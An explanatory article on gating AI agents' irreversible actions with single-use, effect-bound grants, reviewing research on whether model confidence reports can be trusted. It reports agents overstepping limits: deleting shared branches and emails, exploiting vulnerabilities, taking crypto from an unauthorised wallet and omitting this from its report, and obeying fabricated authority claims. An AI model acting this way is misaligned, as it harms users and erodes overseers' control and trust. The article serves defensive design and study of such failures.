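# Single-use authorisation for AI agents' privileged actions, triggered by external signals instead of the model's self-report

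## What does it mean to gate an agent's action on a single-use grant?

Single-use authorisation is a way of controlling software agents built on large language models. The agent does most of its work without interruption, but before certain actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file outside the company or moving money, it needs a permission that covers only that action and expires once the action has run. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules, uses its own signals to decide when the agent needs this permission, and disregards the model's reports about its confidence or the action's safety. No single product or standard defines the whole design, which combines parts from access control, payment security (where some rules link a confirmation code to one amount and one payee), research on model uncertainty and studies of how people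 respond to approval prompts.

### From text to action

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model that a program, called the agent runtime, has connected to tools. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a loop in which a user sends a message to the runtime, the runtime passes the conversation to the model, the model emits tool calls, and the runtime executes them against files, command lines or online services. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. For example, an agent that handles a company's supplier invoices might have tools to read documents, send email, export the ledger and transfer money. Its model might output the function name "transfer" with an account number, an amount and a payment reference. That output is only text, and no money moves until the runtime executes the call.

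If a chatbot misreads an invoice and states the wrong amount, the error has no effect until a person relies on it, and that person may notice. But if an agent makes the same mistake and pays the invoice, the error takes effect at once, and undoing it depends on a bank or the recipient's goodwill. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that security checks belong at the tool call, with permission decided for each action instead of through a broad credential at the start. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

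Most tool calls do little harm even when they go wrong. A privileged action is a tool call whose effect leaves the agent's workspace or is hard to reverse, such as a send, export, transfer or deletion. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a similar list that covered spending money, sending or publishing, and deleting. It also included access to private information. Reading private data is a borderline case because the read itself changes nothing, but it becomes a leak when a later email or export carries the data out.

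Whether a call is privileged can depend on its arguments and the location it affects, not just on which tool it uses. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply. Permanently deleting it is harder to justify, though the two calls may differ in a single argument. On the scientific workflow platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents can edit files in the user's project directories without approval but need it for any write elsewhere in the home directory, partly because they could otherwise change their own permission settings.

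### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of engineering its coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, and treat a shared resource as a private test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output to divert the agent from the user's task. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

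Anthropic has adapted several cases from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness.

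Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* recounts that later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited vulnerabilities to reach systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can argue over whether this was extreme overeagerness or something worse, but a check on the action itself does not have to settle the question. Anthropic likewise concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

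Much of agents' overstepping involves no attacker. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and ran them in 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%), which is evidence against a check that looks only for attackers. More reasoning effort left the overall rate almost unchanged. Because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often an office agent oversteps on an average day.

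Deadline pressure can be enough to make an agent bypass a request process. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer recalls testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form within seconds and tried to change the permission directly.

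### Trigger, grant and place of enforcement

A gate is code that sits between an agent and a tool and determines whether a proposed call runs. Its designer has to choose what triggers the check, what satisfies it and where the check happens, and can get one right but another wrong.

A trigger signal is a rule, a count, a classifier score or a measurement from inside the model that the operator sets and reads, and it sets off the check. Examples are "the payee's account is missing from the supplier register" and "this is the fifth export within an hour". A self-report is anything the model says about its own confidence, uncertainty, intentions or the safety of an action, such as a statement that it is 95% sure of the payee. The operator controls neither how a self-report is produced nor what it means, even though it looks like a measurement. Trigger signals can be wrong too. The false alarm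 rate is the share of harmless actions that a signal flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets pass. Anthropic publishes both for the classifier that screens its coding agent's commands. When a signal fires, the gate can block (refuse the call), ask (hold the call until a grant arrives) or warn (let the call run and tell the agent or a person about the risk).

A grant is a record, made outside the agent, that permits a stated action. The approver may be a person or a separate system. A single-use grant covers one exact action, expires if nobody uses it, and is void once the action has run. Effect binding ties the grant to the tool and its arguments, so changing either makes it invalid. After a redesign, the assistant in Biometric Update's example submits its access request under a grant that names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action.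 The receiving system accepts a matching request once, and access to a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

Many products offer standing permissions, which stay valid for later calls, instead of single-use grants. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the "always allow" option in Claude Code and session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI, another coding agent, as settings that replace many decisions with a single early one. In September 2026, according to Mint, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" in the permission dialog, believing that the agent would still bring offers to him. Meta maintained that the agent had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. Both accounts can be true,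 because the permission worked as labelled but covered an action Robb had not thought of when he gave it.

The check also has to run outside the model, because a rule in the prompt is just more text for the model to process. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but wait for her approval before acting. The blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the rule appears to have been lost while the system was compressing her large inbox into the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop.

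In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) places the check in a hook that the agent framework runs before every tool call. Hidden instructions may still lead the model to request a transfer, but they do not alter the code that evaluates the request. Under the specification, the gate can allow the action, deny it, or escalate it to an approver, and it refuses the action when it cannot complete the check. Uchibeke works for the company behind the specification. The reference implementation did not yet include escalation, the only one of the three decisions that a single-use grant depends on.

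### Asking always, never, or when the model has doubts

An operator could ask a person to approve every action instead of relying on trigger signals. Most of the 15 production systems with runtime approval in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* work roughly this way, with a prompt for each command or external call. But people stop reading prompts when they get dozens of them, which designers call approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Turning the prompts off removes the burden but also the protection, yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with them off.

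In the user reports behind *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% complained about agents that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and 1.2% complained about agents that asked needlessly. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often either failure happens. To address both problems, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes using one set of rules to forbid dangerous actions outright, another to let low-risk actions through, and a human to review the rest. A gate with trigger signals follows the same logic.

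A model that asks for authorisation only when it is unsure may not ask when it has misread an instruction or is following an attacker's. It has read the documents and the conversation, which gives it context that a short rule lacks, but its doubt would have to come from the same process that chose the action. Pochampally tested ten models, first by showing them a proposed action and then by giving them the same scenario as a task to carry out with tools. Every model turned to the user less often when carrying out the task than when judging the action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not identify the cause. Pochampally also found that three of the models followed explicitly written rules almost perfectly, but ordinary code can often check rules that explicit.

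Even when doubt arises, the model may resolve it alone. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model needed test tokens for a cryptocurrency app and took them from a wallet it had no permission to use. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes reasoning that shows the model raising the ethical question, classing the funds as effectively abandoned and going ahead. The model's final report left out where the tokens had come from. They had little real value, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model had substituted its own estimate of harm for the account holder's permission.

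Asking the user is still of some use. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of cases, against 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the agents chose when to ask. With a gate, the question is still asked, but the operator decides when.

### One invoice, one payment

Suppose the invoice agent receives what looks like a routine bill from a known supplier, except that it gives a new bank account. The agent proposes to transfer 4,800 euros to that account. This triggers a rule the operator has set for any payment where the payee's account number first appeared in an incoming document. The rule fires whether the supplier has changed banks or a fraudster has forged the letterhead, since the proposed call looks the same in either case.

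The gate now holds the transfer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a workable way to do this, in which the system stores the call with its exact parameters, sends a request to the approver and later resumes from the stored copy, so that nothing changes in between. The agent can process other invoices while it waits. The approver, perhaps someone in accounts who phones the supplier on a number already on file, issues a grant for one payment of 4,800 euros to that account. The gate checks the held call against the grant, the payment runs and the grant becomes void. If the agent had come back with 4,900 euros or another account number, the grant would not have matched. Payments to accounts long on the company's register go through without a hold or a grant, unless another signal fires.

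### Older ideas behind the design

Most of these parts come from computer security and existed long before language models. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. This alone does not protect the invoice agent, because its job requires the power to transfer money. A single-use grant takes the principle further by limiting that power to one payment at the moment of use. Surapani and colleagues pair least privilege with complete mediation, the rule that a system checks every access when it happens instead of trusting an earlier check.

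A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. An agent that pays a forged invoice is also a confused deputy, because it has genuine access to the bank but an outsider supplied the reason for using it.

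Step-up authentication, used in banking and online accounts, requires an extra check only for risky transactions. A customer can read a balance after an ordinary login but has to confirm a large transfer with a second device. A Biometric Update article calls for the same approach for agents, with a passkey or biometric check for higher-risk requests, so that an agent cannot approve its own requests. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* checked each call against the role of the user behind it but had no step-up check. Its sequel, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), adds one and examines whether the human approved exactly the effect that the agent then produced.

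## How well do models report their own uncertainty?

An operator could set the gate to require a grant whenever the model states less than 90% confidence in an action. Whether this would catch the bad payments depends on the stated confidence's calibration and discrimination, and a score can have either property without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match success rates, so about 80% of the actions given 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination means that the model gives higher scores to its successes than to its failures.

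For a gate, discrimination matters more than calibration. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 payments, of which 80 are correct and 20 go to the wrong account. One model reports 80% confidence for every payment. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold or adjustment to its scores can separate the 20 wrong payments from the rest. A second model reports 99% for each correct payment and 95% for each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 98% when only 80% of the payments are correct, but it discriminates perfectly. A gate set at 90% lets all 20 wrong payments through, while a gate set at 97% stops exactly those 20. An operator can use records of past payments to find the better threshold.

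The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC. As Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, explains, it answers a simple question: if someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random, how likely is the right one to have the higher score? A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For calibration, researchers group similar scores together and average the gap between stated confidence and actual success, which gives the expected calibration error. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It mixes the two properties:

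Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is squared, resolution measures how much the success rate differs between high and low scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. A lower value of the combined measure is better. In the invoice example the first model gets 0.16 and the second 0.18, so the first does better even on this combined measure, although it is useless to a gate.

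Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a real case close to the first model. They compared several confidence signals on 842 factual and mathematical questions, using Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly. After recalibration, their stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But stated confidence had only half the resolution, because the scores stayed close to the average success rate.

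### Agents that estimate their own success

An agent's result depends on many steps, unlike the answer to a single question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to change an existing software project, on average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, it had the task description and could read the code but not run it. During the work, it gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed code change, and in a variant of this review it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

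The table gives the share of tasks solved, the number of percentage points by which the average estimate exceeded that share, and the AUROC.

| Model | Solved | Excess before | Excess after | Excess after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
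| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after reviewing its patches. Its estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%.

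For all three models, estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewing agent had seen more. The evidence is thin, because there were only 100 tasks and none of the differences is statistically reliable. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the early estimate and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the agent's estimate. In one task, involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent gave 45% beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of an option. It gave 82% after reviewing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed. An agent would normally report its confidence to a gate after composing the call, which resembles the review more than the early estimate.

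The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, on 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. But the estimates fell almost as much on tasks the agents solved as on tasks they failed, so the drop was little use as a warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of its tasks. It was underconfident three-quarters of the way through, when its average estimate was 17%, and overconfident when it reviewed the finished patch, when the average was 61%.

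Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overestimates of success by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a model gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but 25% in a bug search, where it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount (11 and 12 points). A standard statistical correction of the ordinary scores gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, which means the instruction helped them tell good patches from bad if the result holds up, but neither model's result was significant on its own. The bug search also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, and all three models still overestimated their success by at least 20 points.

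Newer models also overestimate their chance of success, but by very different amounts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier of two benchmarks, the estimates were on average 13 points too high for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and 22 and 38 points too high for Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are both small enough to run on a consumer device. On the harder benchmark, each gap was two or three points wider. Part of the difference between the models arises because GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the easier tasks, so its average estimate could not be more than 27 points too high. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in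 none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B gave a useful warning by predicting 18%, and it succeeded in one of 32 attempts.

Overconfident scores can still rank actions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence exceeded the success rate under all three methods compared, but the scores were still useful for ranking, and recalibration could in principle turn them into probabilities. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports a different kind of error. A supervising agent read a finished data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70, and where the data contained a real effect, their correlation with the actual rerun results was only 0.34. The agent was hedging rather than overconfident, and a threshold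 on its estimates would have been of little use.

### How much the wording matters

A fixed threshold only makes sense if equivalent requests for confidence produce roughly the same score. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one.

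The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the wording. The change in wording alone moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. DeepSeek Flash had made nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 eight, so a rewording could change about as many decisions as there were errors to catch. No wording was best for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both new wordings lowered Claude Sonnet 5's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

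Larger changes of format can make reported confidence even less consistent. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the answers in much the same order, and the researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

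Under the scoring rule, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected gain from answering of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. The models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they passed in 26.8% of those cases when the third format allowed it.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found more stability in stated confidence, with an average robustness score of 0.91 when the researchers changed the confidence question and 0.99 when they changed only the request for an answer. Changing the scale or single words reduced stability less than switching to verbal expressions of confidence, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. This fits with the poor results of Ghosh and colleagues, who combined small models with large changes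 of format. An operator who uses a larger model and never changes the question can expect less noise, though Meyer and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that some remains.

Text unrelated to the answer can also shift a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a short remark placed before the task raised the stated confidence of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whether the remark was critical, approving or irrelevant. The tone of the prompt could also weaken the link between stated confidence and the probabilities the model assigned internally. Adding an instruction to be well calibrated made no significant difference.

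Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for prompt changes that would lower stated confidence, and cut it by up to 30% on average. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, which newer systems have since replaced. The nearest newer evidence comes from the 2026 experiments with remarks and paraphrases, which show that stated confidence is still sensitive to prompt changes. Those experiments are not replications, because they did not involve a search for the most damaging text. For a gate that opens on high confidence, upward shifts matter most, since a lower number only produces extra requests.

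### What a numerical self-report measures

A model's reported confidence can be wrong because the model misjudges its own state, or because the report has little to do with that state. Introspection tests try to separate these cases by comparing the report with a measurement of the model's internal state.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using both the models' self-reports and their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For wellbeing, for example, they instructed a model to answer neutral questions first in a happy manner and then in a sad one, and took the difference between the average activations. This difference gave them a probe, a simple formula that scores later activations on a scale from sad to happy. They then ran 100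 ten-turn conversations with each model and asked it at every turn to rate the state from 0 to 9.

As the conversations went on, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell. The ratings matched the internal state much better after the question than before it. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when the researchers read it before the question, and 13.6% when they read it at the start of the answer. Asking the question changed the internal state by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply changed it just as much.

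A model's rating of its own state can depend on its internal activity and still be a poor measure of that state. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. But a rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only nine. A model asked how interested it was might give a number that depended as much on its measured wellbeing as on its measured interest. Larger models did no better. The ratings covered emotional states, so the result applies to confidence in an action only by analogy.

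A model's report about itself can also be accurate without introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on something in the model that the input does not reveal, and it must come from a representation of the model's own states, not directly from those states. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

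Stated confidence may work similarly. A model could give a lower confidence score for an invoice with an odd layout because such invoices look difficult, even if it had no access to how it processed this one. The score would be useful, but the operator could get the same information by applying an ordinary rule to the invoice.

The evidence is better for a limited form of self-monitoring. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of ten positions in a text, without changing the text, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be correct 10% of the time. The three models averaged 54%, 44% and 66%, and random disturbances of the same strength did not produce the effect. The researchers also traced the reports to small groups of attention heads, the parts of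 a model that carry information between positions in the text. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and another influenced which position it named.

These figures come from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the concepts that the models located best. The reports also depended on the answer format. When the positions were labelled with shuffled digits, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials where nothing had been changed.

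Researchers disagree about whether such results count as introspection. Singh and colleagues tested four open-weight models with prompts that steered them towards a concept through text alone. The models often reported this as interference with their activations, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying its source. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is already a form of introspective access if the report depends on that change. An operator does not need to settle this, because detecting an artificial disturbance is a different task from estimating the chance that a payment will reach the right supplier.

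### Where inflated confidence comes from

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces overconfidence to particular parts of small models. The researchers had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and left the other text unchanged. In some cases the model's preference for a high number fell sharply, even though the answer was now correct. The researchers compared the two versions of these cases to find the components that raised the stated confidence.

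Most of those components were in the middle and late layers, and largely the same ones appeared across three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%. Adjusting the ten leading components while the model stated its confidence cut the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B.

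The results suggest that much of the inflation comes from mechanisms active when the model states its confidence, so a high score may not reflect strong evidence for the answer. The repair has limited use for operators because it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have. Lower calibration error also does not by itself make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. For example, a model that gave every answer a score equal to its average success rate would have a low calibration error.

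### When self-reports are useful

Models may still have a usable sense of uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. They measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer in the first round, corrected for calibration. In GPT-4o, this measure predicted which questions the model would later decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other explanations tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. A separate verbal confidence rating also helped predict when each of the four models would decline, though it distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the internal measure.

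To test for causation, the researchers directly changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. So internal confidence affects what a model does. An operator can sometimes read this confidence directly, which makes it a trigger signal rather than a self-report.

The same experiments also show the limits of letting the model decide whether to answer. GPT-4o got only 36% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of them, and 31% of the answers it did give were still wrong. Gemma 3 27B largely failed to follow an instruction to decline below a stated level of confidence when the researchers used the wording that worked for GPT-4o. It followed the instruction only after they generated 20 paraphrases and picked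 the most effective one.

On short factual questions, a model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones very well. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further answers, which takes three more calls to the model, reached only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because models repeat their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors. These results are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors. Agreement was the better signal in Ghosh and colleagues' study, but they drew ten samples from smaller models and included mathematics.

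Asking a model to check its own answer has mixed results. Phalod asked models whether their answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the next word as a confidence score. On a set of science questions, this score gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a score based on the average probability of the words in the answer. On questions about common misconceptions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667. For TinyLlama-1.1B, the check lowered the AUROC on the misconception questions from 0.562 to 0.363, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. The total probability of the answer's words, which doesn't require a second call to the model, often did as well as the check or better.

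### What this accuracy would mean for a gate

AUROC ranges from about 0.55 for coding agents to 0.95 for trivia questions, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. Suppose an operator wants to stop 90% of failures, and the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width. A gate with an AUROC of 0.62, the figure for GPT-5.2-Codex's advance estimates, would also stop about 80% of the successes, while one with an AUROC of 0.95 would stop about 15%. Real scores do not follow neat curves, but they would have to differ greatly from these for the first gate to be useful.

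Privileged actions probably fall somewhere between trivia questions and coding tasks. Checking whether an account number matches a supplier register is closer to trivia, while judging whether a deletion will break somebody else's work is closer to coding. None of these experiments measured confidence in payments, exports or deletions, and a task that fails its tests is not the same as a harmful action. Judged on accuracy alone, a self-report carries some information, but its error varies with the model, the task and the wording of the question. An operator who wanted to use it would have to measure its miss rate and false alarm rate on the agent's own actions, keep the wording fixed, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changed. Even a self-report that passed this test would only estimate whether a payment is correct, not whether anyone has authorised it.

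## Why should the model's own judgement not open the gate?

Even if an operator solved the measurement problems and had a self-report that separated good payments from bad ones as well as any other signal, there would still be three arguments against letting it open the gate. First, confidence that an action will succeed is not permission to take it. Second, whatever leads an agent to a wrong action can also lead it to a wrong report. Third, models differ, so an operator who swaps one for another also changes which actions need approval. These arguments are not equally strong, and each has exceptions.

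### Confidence is not permission

An agent's confidence is its estimate of a fact, such as whether an account belongs to the supplier, while permission is a decision by somebody entitled to make it. The invoice agent can be 99% sure of the account, and right, while the company is withholding payment because the goods arrived damaged. Better calibration would not prevent an unauthorised payment here, because the agent's estimate is already correct.

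*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an operation's requirements should trigger a pause, however confident the model is. It describes three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, required information is missing, as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm something the action depends on, such as whether an earlier step worked. In an authority gap, the action would create a commitment or make a high-impact change that nobody has clearly approved. The operator's policy lists the actions that need approval, partly because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and partly because choosing those actions is often a legal or commercial decision.

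The model's confidence matters more for some of these gaps than for others. If the model doubts that a server has restarted, that doubt is useful, and a quick check can resolve it. A missing field shows up in the tool's specification whether or not the model notices it, and an authority gap remains however confident the model is.

An agent can reasonably estimate whether the user would approve an action, instead of asking, when the operator has left that action to the agent's discretion. Human assistants rely on such estimates all day, and so do agents, since nobody approves every file an agent reads. But an estimate can't replace approval for actions the operator has reserved, because the point of asking is to get a decision from someone who may know more and who answers for the outcome. The OpenAI model that took test tokens from a stranger's wallet had made such an estimate.

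### One context produces both the action and the report

A model reads the operator's instructions, its stored notes and the results of its tools as one sequence of text. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that a claim of authority inside untrusted content is just more text, which the model cannot verify by reading. If the model tries to delete files because of a false claim, that claim has already affected its judgement of whether the deletion is authorised.

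When Leong repeated an experiment that gave models a fabricated claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini again called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Two other models served as blind judges and never agreed that it had treated the claim as fabricated. The first version of Leong's paper, from August 2026, had seemed to show that models recognise false claims and act on them anyway. It reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the fabrication in 98.7% of trials and issued the deletion call in 99.3%. But the detection score came from a keyword search that mostly matched denials, such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". In an October revision, Leong tells readers not to cite the August version for its headline results.

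The corrected results make self-reports look less useful as a safeguard. In a further run on ten models, 509 responses included a deletion call despite an instruction to reflect first. Both judges found stated doubt in only 25. A gate that opened whenever the model expressed no doubt would have let through the other 484, or 95%.

Still, reflection often prevented the deletion. In the repeat of the original experiment, GPT-5.5 issued the deletion call in all 150 trials without the instruction to reflect and in none with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 133 to none. This is a good reason to ask a model to reflect, but the effect depends on the wording. GPT-4.1-mini issued the call in 6 of 150 trials under one version of the instruction and in all 150 under another. A model may also express doubt when nothing is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in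 all 150 trials.

### What a check outside the model guarantees

Leong also built a gate, called a reference monitor. It rejects unsigned or altered records before they reach the model, and compares each tool call with the scope of a signed token. In 750 of 1,350 sandbox trials, the monitor received a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record, and it rejected all of them. None of the 83 attempts to delete a file outside a token's scope succeeded. A simple comparison of path names would have allowed 34 of them.

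The trials produced no unauthorised deletions because the code blocks any call that its token does not cover. A single unauthorised deletion would have revealed a bug, and the lack of any is not evidence about the models' judgement. Leong describes the trials as a test of whether the code works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would withstand attackers who adapt to it. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the implementation, which Leong fixed.

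How often models attempt such calls is much harder to measure. Leong ran 14,294 trials across 29 model endpoints in which the task gave no good reason to delete a protected folder. The average rate of deletion calls was 1.21% under the scoring rule set in advance. It was 12.9% under a rule, chosen after seeing the data, that also counted calls on a parent folder, and 20.2% if any deletion call counted. The monitor's guarantee holds whichever figure is right.

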